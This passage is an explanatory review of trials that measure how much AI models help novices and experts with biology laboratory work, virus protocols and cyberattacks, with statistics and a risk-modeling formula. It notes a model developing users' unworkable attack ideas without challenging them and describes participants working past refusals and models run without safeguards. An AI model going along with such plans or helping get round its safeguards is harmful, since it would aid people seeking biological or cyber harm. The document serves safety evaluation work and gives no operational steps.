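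The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down. That may be right, but the results on the simulated networks can't show how fast models are improving, because the April and December tests used different networks and AISI couldn't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy was. The next version of Zero Energy will test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold within it, which should at least show which part of the attack is difficult for them.

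Some harder tests still leave room for models to improve. In FrontierCyber, built by the security company Irregular, models attack real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model completed any at the top level.

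## Running a controlled trial with people

Tests of a model working alone leave out the person who would use it, so researchers also run randomized controlled trials with volunteers. Active Site's trial in the summer of 2025 is the largest public one to test novices' work in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in enough detail to show how each design choice affects how to interpret the result. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, had called for harder tests two years earlier.

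*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is a useful standard for comparison, with 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It appeared after Active Site's trial, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research.

### Designing the trial

**Participants.** Under the guidelines, researchers should define participants by their knowledge of the subject and their experience with AI. Active Site recruited 153 adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the general population's average. The participants therefore probably learned faster than most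 laboratory beginners would.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The guidelines recommend grouping people by expertise and familiarity with AI before assigning them, so that one group doesn't get more skilled people by chance. Active Site grouped them only by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions. It surveyed their backgrounds in the fifth session, whereas the guidelines call for doing so before assignment. The two groups were similar on most measures, but the AI group had 12 people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, compared with 3 in the internet group. That difference would be more likely to help the AI group than to hold it back.

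The internet group, which served as the comparison group, could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post in them. Active Site blocked email, messaging, chatbots and the AI summaries that appear in search results. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to an internet without AI. A developer would need a different comparison group to measure what one new model adds to the models already available.

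People in a comparison group can easily cheat by using AI, since the tools are free and widely available. Active Site tracked activity on the laptops it supplied and asked participants about AI use when they left. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. This is the right way to find out what a model could do for someone who gets round its safeguards. To estimate the risk from the product as sold, testers would leave the classifiers on.

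The guidelines favour using the same model version for the whole trial. Active Site instead added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, on days 28 and 35 of the 39-day study. A real attacker would also switch to a better model, but the change means nobody can attribute the result to a particular model.

All participants received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups. It covered writing prompts, using images and spotting made-up answers, but used no examples from the study. The right amount of training depends on the threat model, since four hours may be too much to represent someone acting on impulse and far too little to represent someone who has planned an attack for a year.

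The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The team called cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production the core tasks because making a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three. The materials were low-risk, and the virus can't reproduce on its own. Active Site also used unrelated materials in different tasks so that participants could not combine their results into anything dangerous.

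Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with as many attempts as they liked.

Each task had a measurable standard for success and a lower one, called a milestone, for partial success. The guidelines call for a single main outcome, fixed in advance, and Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks.

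The team changed some of the standards during and after the trial. On the second day, so few people were passing the micropipetting task that the team let those who met an easier standard move on. After the trial, it cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure, partly because it had supplied too little material for anyone to reach that figure reliably. Changing a standard afterwards can let researchers pick the result they want, but the team made this change before the people analysing the results knew who had used AI.

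**Blinding.** The participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who measured their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed those from both groups. The statisticians wrote their analysis code before learning which group was which.

Active Site publicly registered its main hypothesis and outcome before the trial started, which makes it hard to drop a disappointing outcome later. It registered the detailed statistical plan during the study, before anyone analysing the data knew which group each participant was in. That plan replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.

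The guidelines also ask researchers to disclose support from AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the trial's three funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

To choose a sample size, researchers have to guess how often each group will succeed. Active Site's planners assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If that difference was real, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. This calculation used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

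For new claims about AI, the guidelines set a stricter significance threshold of 0.005. Under the planners' assumptions, a two-sided test at that level would need about 140 people in each group. The stricter threshold is meant to prevent early false positives, which could mislead a young field. But in a safety trial, a false positive may lead to unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect may lead to the release of a dangerous model. A developer worried mainly about missing an effect has good reason to prefer the looser threshold.

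### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI. The *risk ratio* (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table compares the results with the planners' assumptions, using the rounded task results from Active Site's summary.

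| Task | Internet group, assumed | Internet group, actual | AI group, assumed | AI group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Not used in planning | 78% | Not used in planning | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | Not used in planning | 7% | Not used in planning | 10% |
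| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a *p*-value of 0.059. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of those without. The difference was significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.025) but far from meeting the stricter threshold of 0.005. It is also weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone assigned to a group, because dropping people after assignment can upset the balance between groups. The team tested several tasks without adjusting for this, which makes at least one significant result by chance more likely.

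The planners had expected AI to help least with cell culture and most with molecular cloning, but the reverse happened. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but for cloning the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

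The virus production result is harder to interpret because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting it, and more people in the AI group did. Of those who passed cell culture, 14 of 53 with AI (26 percent) went on to produce the virus, compared with 9 of 42 without (21 percent). This is a smaller relative gap than in the table. Even this comparison is imperfect, since the people who passed cell culture with AI's help may differ from those who passed without it.

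The trial also recorded how far people got in the four main tasks, which Hong and colleagues divided into 22 steps. On 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model of the furthest step each person reached is therefore more informative. It gave a probability of between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

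### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The main result rests on nine people. If one more person with AI had finished, the two groups' success rates would have been almost identical.

Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant. Suppose AI really doubled the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The success rate would rise from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and the AI group would most likely have nine or ten successes. The researchers would usually have reported no significant difference, even though AI had nearly doubled the number of people who could do the work.

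Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's statistical power using the internet group's actual success rate. The trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the success rate to about 17 percent. By a standard approximation, a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had.

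The planners predicted the internet group's success at cell culture almost exactly, but were far too optimistic about cloning and virus production. Experts and practised forecasters also expected higher success rates. The guidelines recommend pilot studies to check whether a task is so hard that almost everyone fails. Active Site ran pilots, and Hong and colleagues now think larger pilots or a longer trial may be necessary.

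A null result can still rule out large effects. The 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The trial would offer some reassurance to a developer that had decided beforehand that an increase of 10 points would be too much, but it could not rule out an increase above a 5-point limit. The guidelines suggest this approach, called equivalence testing, for researchers who want to show that an effect is small or absent. Researchers must say in advance how much uplift they could accept, which the developers' thresholds mostly don't specify.

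Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on results from the others. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5 percent.

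The same model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32, although the AI group had done slightly worse. The evidence for that benefit comes largely from results on the separate tasks. Relying on those results is reasonable if AI helps in roughly the same way on every task, but less so if bad advice made cloning an exception. The team also chose this analysis after the trial had produced so few successes, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Still, mid-2025 AI models most plausibly provide a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

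### What could make the result too low or too high

A trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, and in this trial poor use may have limited how much the models helped. Some participants hardly used the models. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. That figure leaves out uploads to Claude, which the team could not count, so the true share may be lower. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial with computer-based tasks, in which models alone often did better than novices using them.

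It is less clear that using AI more would have improved results. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and neither were people who uploaded more images. But these comparisons are also imprecise, and people may have turned to AI more when they were struggling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. During the study, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

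The result may also be too low for a release decision today because the models are old. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. After a model's release, other companies may also build tools that make it easier for novices to use.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did not have to hide their work. It also simplified the cloning and separated the tasks, so mistakes in one did not carry over to the next. The virus they made is generally considered easier to produce than influenza.

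These advantages raise the success rate in both groups, so they don't necessarily exaggerate uplift. As with any trial confined to laboratory work, the direction of the error depends on how much the model would help with the steps left out. The time limit has a similarly uncertain effect. Participants had 156 hours, about four working weeks, and could not study at home. With another six months, the AI group might have pulled ahead, or the internet group might have caught up.

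### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier experiment had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. The task, over three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five people had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet.

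On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one in the internet group, which had no AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without it. Given two confirmed successes in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant even if all five people with AI had succeeded.

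The researchers also had an expert help anyone who got stuck, so that everyone would complete as much of the work as possible. This probably narrowed the gap, since the people without AI needed more help. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the study as a pilot and did not claim to have measured the size of the effect.

Its observations may be more useful than its scores, because a pass/fail score would not have recorded the problems people had with the models. In early sessions, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It frequently told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have, and many found it distracting. Using o1 seemed to solve these problems, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

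Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies shouldn't rely on tests of statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage. The 2026 guidelines recommend nearly the opposite, with larger samples and a stricter threshold, but also recommend interviews and recordings to explain the results. A detailed description can show where a model helps, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs an estimate of how much it helps, which a study of ten people can't provide.

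The pilot's recommendations on task design are more persuasive. The team wanted a task that almost nobody could complete without AI, divided into segments that people could attempt even if they had failed the previous one. Active Site's trial shows that a very hard task is not enough, because people with AI may fail it too. But separate segments would have helped there, because everyone could have tried virus production, giving the researchers more data and a fairer comparison.

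The team also offered a rule of thumb for sample size. If an attacker would go ahead with only a 1 percent chance of success, the group with AI should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect uplift that leads to success about that often. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 63 percent.

### Cost, time and newer models

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR by one of the people who ran it. That is about $12,400 per participant. The same post gives estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can reuse a question set, but models now often beat the experts on it within months.

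If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 440 people in each group would cost about $11 million. The actual cost would probably be lower because most costs are fixed. The post also describes adding another model as straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That may be true logistically, but comparing several models separately would require smaller groups or more participants.

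According to the post, the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year, including the time to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a trial like this before each release.

Active Site says it wants to repeat the trial as models improve, but no results from a repeat with 2026 models appear to be public. The closest evidence is SecureBio and RAND's review of the participants' transcripts, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). It argues that both bad advice and a lack of practical skill held novices back, and reports that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and the right way to assemble them, both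 of which a mid-2025 model had got wrong.

Better advice on cloning could have changed the main result. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at both cell culture and virus production, but only 4 of them also succeeded at cloning. If all 14 had succeeded at cloning, they would have completed the core tasks, and the group would have had one more success than the trial needed for a significant difference. Better cloning advice alone could not have raised the number above 14, and some of those people would probably still have made mistakes at the bench.

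## What other trials found, and why they disagree

Active Site's trial found no significant benefit from AI in the laboratory, but other trials using models of about the same age found that AI made novices several times more successful. These large gains were on written or computer-based work, such as answering questions and drafting protocols. The gains shrank or disappeared when people had to complete a whole job, even one done entirely on a computer.

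In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students and found slight improvements in their answers about making biological threats, none of them statistically significant. That same year, RAND found that chatbots made no significant difference to people's plans for biological attacks, although the chatbots' refusals hindered some participants.

### Novices answering biology questions

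Scale AI and SecureBio's trial, by Zhang and colleagues, had 57 novices in two groups. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through 206 written tasks from six question sets over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one longer task on a computer, either with or without AI. People with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. People without AI could use the internet, but with no AI summaries in their search results.

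The paper's abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase, so novices with AI still typically got more than four in five answers wrong. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracy rates when correct answers are rare, but the gap grows as they become more common.

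The gains varied widely between tasks. Novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test from 10.4 to 41.3 percent. The largest gain was in designing DNA fragments, one of the *ABC-Bench* tasks, where scores rose from 16.7 to 77.8 percent. Both groups scored zero on the task of disguising fragments from suppliers' checks.

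AI also made no significant difference to a six-part virology exercise that took up to 13 hours. People with AI scored 53.4 percent, and people without it scored 58.2 percent. Both groups had received the scientific paper that describes the method, so nobody had to search for it, and the team suspects this removed much of AI's advantage. The team also accidentally left a required part of the task out of the participants' instructions, which makes this result less reliable.

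Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. This comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each virology question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Some of the novices also had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than most beginners would.

Even so, the models usually scored higher alone than novices did using AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent and novices using AI scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 percent. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the trial used only 18 questions from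 that test, so the novices' lead is about one question. Some participants had also found the questions online, so the team stopped collecting data on that test early.

### Novices writing virus protocols

AISI's figure of 4.7 for non-experts writing virus-recovery protocols is also an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. AISI's report doesn't give either group's success rate, and the same ratio could describe very different results. If 5 percent of people with only the internet had succeeded, about 20 percent would have succeeded with AI. If half had succeeded with only the internet, about 82 percent would have succeeded with AI.

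Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". If that figure is an odds ratio, success could be four times as likely with AI or only about 1.6 times as likely, depending on the success rate without it. A developer would need the actual rates to estimate how many more people could write a working protocol.

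AISI scores protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It also checked in a laboratory whether selected protocols were feasible, which makes the scale more credible than one based only on graders' opinions.

In AISI's internal studies, novices did laboratory work themselves. The report states that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and no comparison with people who lacked AI. In Active Site's trial, a few people succeeded with only the internet, so success with a model isn't enough to show uplift. The link between heavier use and success is also ambiguous, because determined people may ask more questions and keep trying for longer. Active Site found no significant link between use and success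 in cell culture.

### People attacking computer systems

AISI also commissioned a trial from RAND of whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, only half of whom could use AI. Participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. The models included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

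Participants attempted three attacks, each made up of a series of challenges. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND describes its estimates for whole attacks as generally insignificant. If half of the participants were novices, for example, an increase from 20 to 38 percent would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The difference between the two skill groups is even less certain.

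AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but didn't help equally at every stage. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

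Results from a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite about who benefits. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced teams with AI agents did much better than those without, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The competition compared 120 teams using AI with 958 that did not. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. They also used agents, which can carry out a series of actions themselves, while RAND's participants used chatbots.

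That difference seems to matter a great deal. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using its Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. Human participants with eight hours and a chatbot had failed at the harder challenges.

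Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is plausible, but they ran the agent themselves and did not test whether novices could. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on another model's progress against the same target. Like AISI's simulated networks, the challenges also had no defenders.

### Trials with PhD-level biologists

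Anthropic has run small trials with novices and experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 partly because it found notable uplift in its novice trials.

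The later trials used PhD-level biologists with no expertise in biological weapons. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult but published virus from synthetic DNA. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

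Protocols that experts wrote with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than those written with only the internet. But no one produced a complete or workable protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures.

Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures notable, which means passing about 90 percent of the 18 checks. If failures were independent, about 15 percent of protocols at that level would have no critical failures, compared with less than 1 percent at the level the Mythos Preview group reached. Failures probably cluster in weaker protocols, so the real figures could be higher. Anthropic also warns that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

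People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. The earlier group had the same 16 hours but could spread them over four days instead of three. Each group had about ten people, so the older model's apparent advantage could be due to chance or the extra day.

When Mythos Preview worked on the protocol alone, it averaged 4.0 critical failures across five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it. As in Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with a model did not clearly do better than the model alone, although this time the people had relevant scientific training.

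In another trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged that no plan was both substantially improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison group that worked without the model, so the trial can show that the plans had flaws but not how much the model helped.

Anthropic's specialists in virology and weapons defence got further. Most worked with the model to produce a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps would still take substantial outside expertise. Their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. This suggests more specialised users can get more out of a model, but these experts might have produced good plans without it.

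The small number of experts remains a problem in Anthropic's later assessments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach the company's second biology threshold. But it notes that the decision relied heavily on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

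### The results compared

| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Biology questions and computer tasks | Internet only | Accuracy about 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
| AISI, protocols | Non-experts, number not given | Not named | Write a virus-recovery protocol | Internet only | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
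| AISI, laboratory | Novices, number not given | Not named | Hard laboratory tasks | None reported | Novices can succeed with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models | Core laboratory steps for making a virus | Internet only | 6.6% completed them without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Three simulated cyberattacks | No AI | Mostly insignificant; on the easiest attack, up 18 points for novices and 5 for technical users |
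| Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude without safeguards | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Basic internet resources | Notable uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's 2026 protocol trial | 28 PhD-level biologists | Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview | Write a protocol for a difficult virus | Internet only | Significantly better protocols with Mythos Preview, but none complete |
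| Anthropic's 2026 scenario trial | 10 PhD-level biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Plan a catastrophic biological attack | None reported | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

### Explaining the gap

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Active Site did not. Both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference can't be due to newer models. RAND's trial used models of about the same age.

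Low statistical power explains some of the gap. Active Site's combined estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical laboratory task by 1.4, with an upper limit of 2.62. Assuming a baseline success rate of 5 percent, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio converts to a ratio of success rates with a lower limit of about 2.4. An effect of about 2.5 times would therefore barely fit both trials. AI probably helped more with the written tasks than with the laboratory tasks.

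Low statistical power is a bigger problem in RAND's trial, which divided participants by skill and so had fewer people in each comparison. Anthropic got a statistically significant result from much smaller groups, partly because it counted the failures in each protocol instead of recording only whether anyone succeeded.

The trials may therefore disagree partly because they measure success differently. A question set gives credit for each correct answer, while an attack counts only if someone finishes it. RAND found most uplift at the start of its attacks, and Anthropic's biologists improved their protocols without completing one. Active Site's participants also tended to get further with AI, although no more of them finished. In all three cases, AI seems to help people with parts of a job more than it helps them finish it.

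Trials can also differ in what they count as "feasible". AISI's non-experts wrote feasible virus-recovery protocols more often with AI than without it, but Anthropic's PhD-level biologists wrote none that would work, even with a model released later. Anthropic may have chosen a harder virus or marked the protocols more strictly. The two results can be combined only if the same graders mark both sets of protocols.

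The most obvious reason for novices to do worse in a laboratory than on paper is that they lack hands-on skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for untrained people in biology. Active Site's results are consistent with this, but its participants also received bad advice on cloning. RAND's results show that novices can fail to complete a whole job even when it involves no manual work. Researchers could distinguish a lack of skill from faulty protocols by having experienced technicians carry out protocols that novices had written with AI. If the protocols worked, the novices' main problem would be their laboratory skills.

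The evidence is stronger that people struggle to recognise wrong answers. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 83 percent of participants with AI tried to check its answers. When they reported being 100 percent confident, their average accuracy was only about 45 percent, compared with about 35 percent for people without AI. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better, so some probably rejected correct advice.

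Experts can also miss a model's mistakes outside their own specialism. Several of Anthropic's experts thought Mythos Preview helped most where they knew least, but one warned that this impression might come from being unable to spot its mistakes there. Graders in the scenario trial also noted that the model developed users' unworkable ideas without challenging them.

Refusals may have reduced uplift in RAND's trial. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up requests. But refusals can't explain the failures in Anthropic's protocol trial, because that version of the model did not refuse. They also probably don't explain Active Site's result, because its participants used models without safety classifiers.

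Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting round safeguards, but their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use goes further than the evidence allows. Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems, which a model has little reason to refuse. On the long virology exercise, two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the requests. The figure also comes from AI models' classification of participants' notes, which found signs of refusals among 22 percent of participants working without AI, who had no model to refuse them. A better test would randomly give people either the normal version of a model or one that doesn't refuse.

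In most of the novice trials, people without AI could use the internet, which helps more with some tasks than others. A video can show how to handle cells, but few websites explain why a particular virology experiment failed. AI therefore has more room to improve scores on troubleshooting questions. The long virology exercise somewhat supports this explanation, because AI's advantage disappeared when everyone had the key paper. An attacker who already has the right source may gain less from a model than these question sets suggest.

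The newer model is a more likely explanation for the difference between RAND's two studies, but the second study also replaced the chatbot with an agent that could carry out the attack, and the participants with researchers who mostly let the agent work. RAND would have to give novices both older and newer models, each as a chatbot and as an agent, to find out which change mattered most. The effect of newer models on laboratory work is still largely unknown.

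No public controlled trial appears to have compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without AI. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very short or limited to ten or fewer people. The main ones involved novices. Trained biologists might gain much more from AI than novices, or they might gain little on routine work they already know how to do. A trial would therefore need tasks difficult even for them, such as an unfamiliar technique from a neighbouring field.

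Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge. Until such results are available, a developer judging how much a model could help an expert team has to rely mainly on written plans and experts' opinions. Active Site's result offers little reassurance about such a team, because its participants lacked skills the team would already have.

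## From ability to expected harm

Knowing exactly how much a model helps novices in a laboratory is not enough to estimate expected harm, which also depends on how many people try to cause harm, how often they get through the other steps, and how much damage a success does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines these factors with a formula borrowed from other high-risk industries. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt gets through every step, times the damage from a success.

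### Multiplying the steps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt an attack with four steps. Each person obtains the materials with probability 0.5, makes the weapon with probability 0.05, prepares it for use with probability 0.3 and releases it effectively with probability 0.4. The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.003. Twenty attempts a year would produce an average of 0.06 successes a year, or about one every 17 years. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $60 million a year.

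A model that raised the second step from 0.05 to 0.1 would double the total to $120 million. Raising the first step from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply it by only 1.8, to $108 million, despite a gain of 40 percentage points instead of five. Doubling any step doubles the total, but an easy step has little room to improve. Testers look for the bottleneck because perfect help with the second step could multiply the harm by 20, while perfect help with the first could at most double it.

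An uplift of 10 percentage points would raise the harm by a fifth if it applied to the first step and triple it if it applied to the second. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate by Righetti and Halstead of how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

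### What the multiplication leaves out

The probability for each step should be measured among people who have already completed the earlier ones. Multiplying the average success rates for the steps can badly underestimate the chance of completing them all, because someone who is good at one step is often good at the next. In Active Site's trial, 12 percent of the internet group produced the virus and 18 percent succeeded at cloning. If the two were unrelated, about 2 percent of the group would have done both, but 6.6 percent did. Five of the nine people who produced the virus had also succeeded at cloning. These counts are small, but an error of this kind would make a developer underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

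Dependence can also make uplift look more dangerous than it is. The people a model gets past one step may be the least likely to manage the next. If so, the number who finish will rise by less than the formula predicts.

The number of attempts can change too. If a model doubles the chance of success and the better odds attract three times as many attackers, the expected harm rises sixfold. Defenders may respond by improving their security, which would reduce the harm. The formula doesn't work for attacks that nobody attempts today, because any multiple of zero is zero. For those, someone has to guess how many people would try once a model made the attack possible.

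Expected harm also does not show how likely different amounts of harm are. A 6 percent chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $60 million have the same expected value, but a government might prepare for them very differently. Decision-makers may therefore want to know the probability that harm exceeds some level as well as the average.

### What forecasters made of one trial

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied how people convert a laboratory result into a risk estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks in Active Site's trial, before its results came out. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

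| | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

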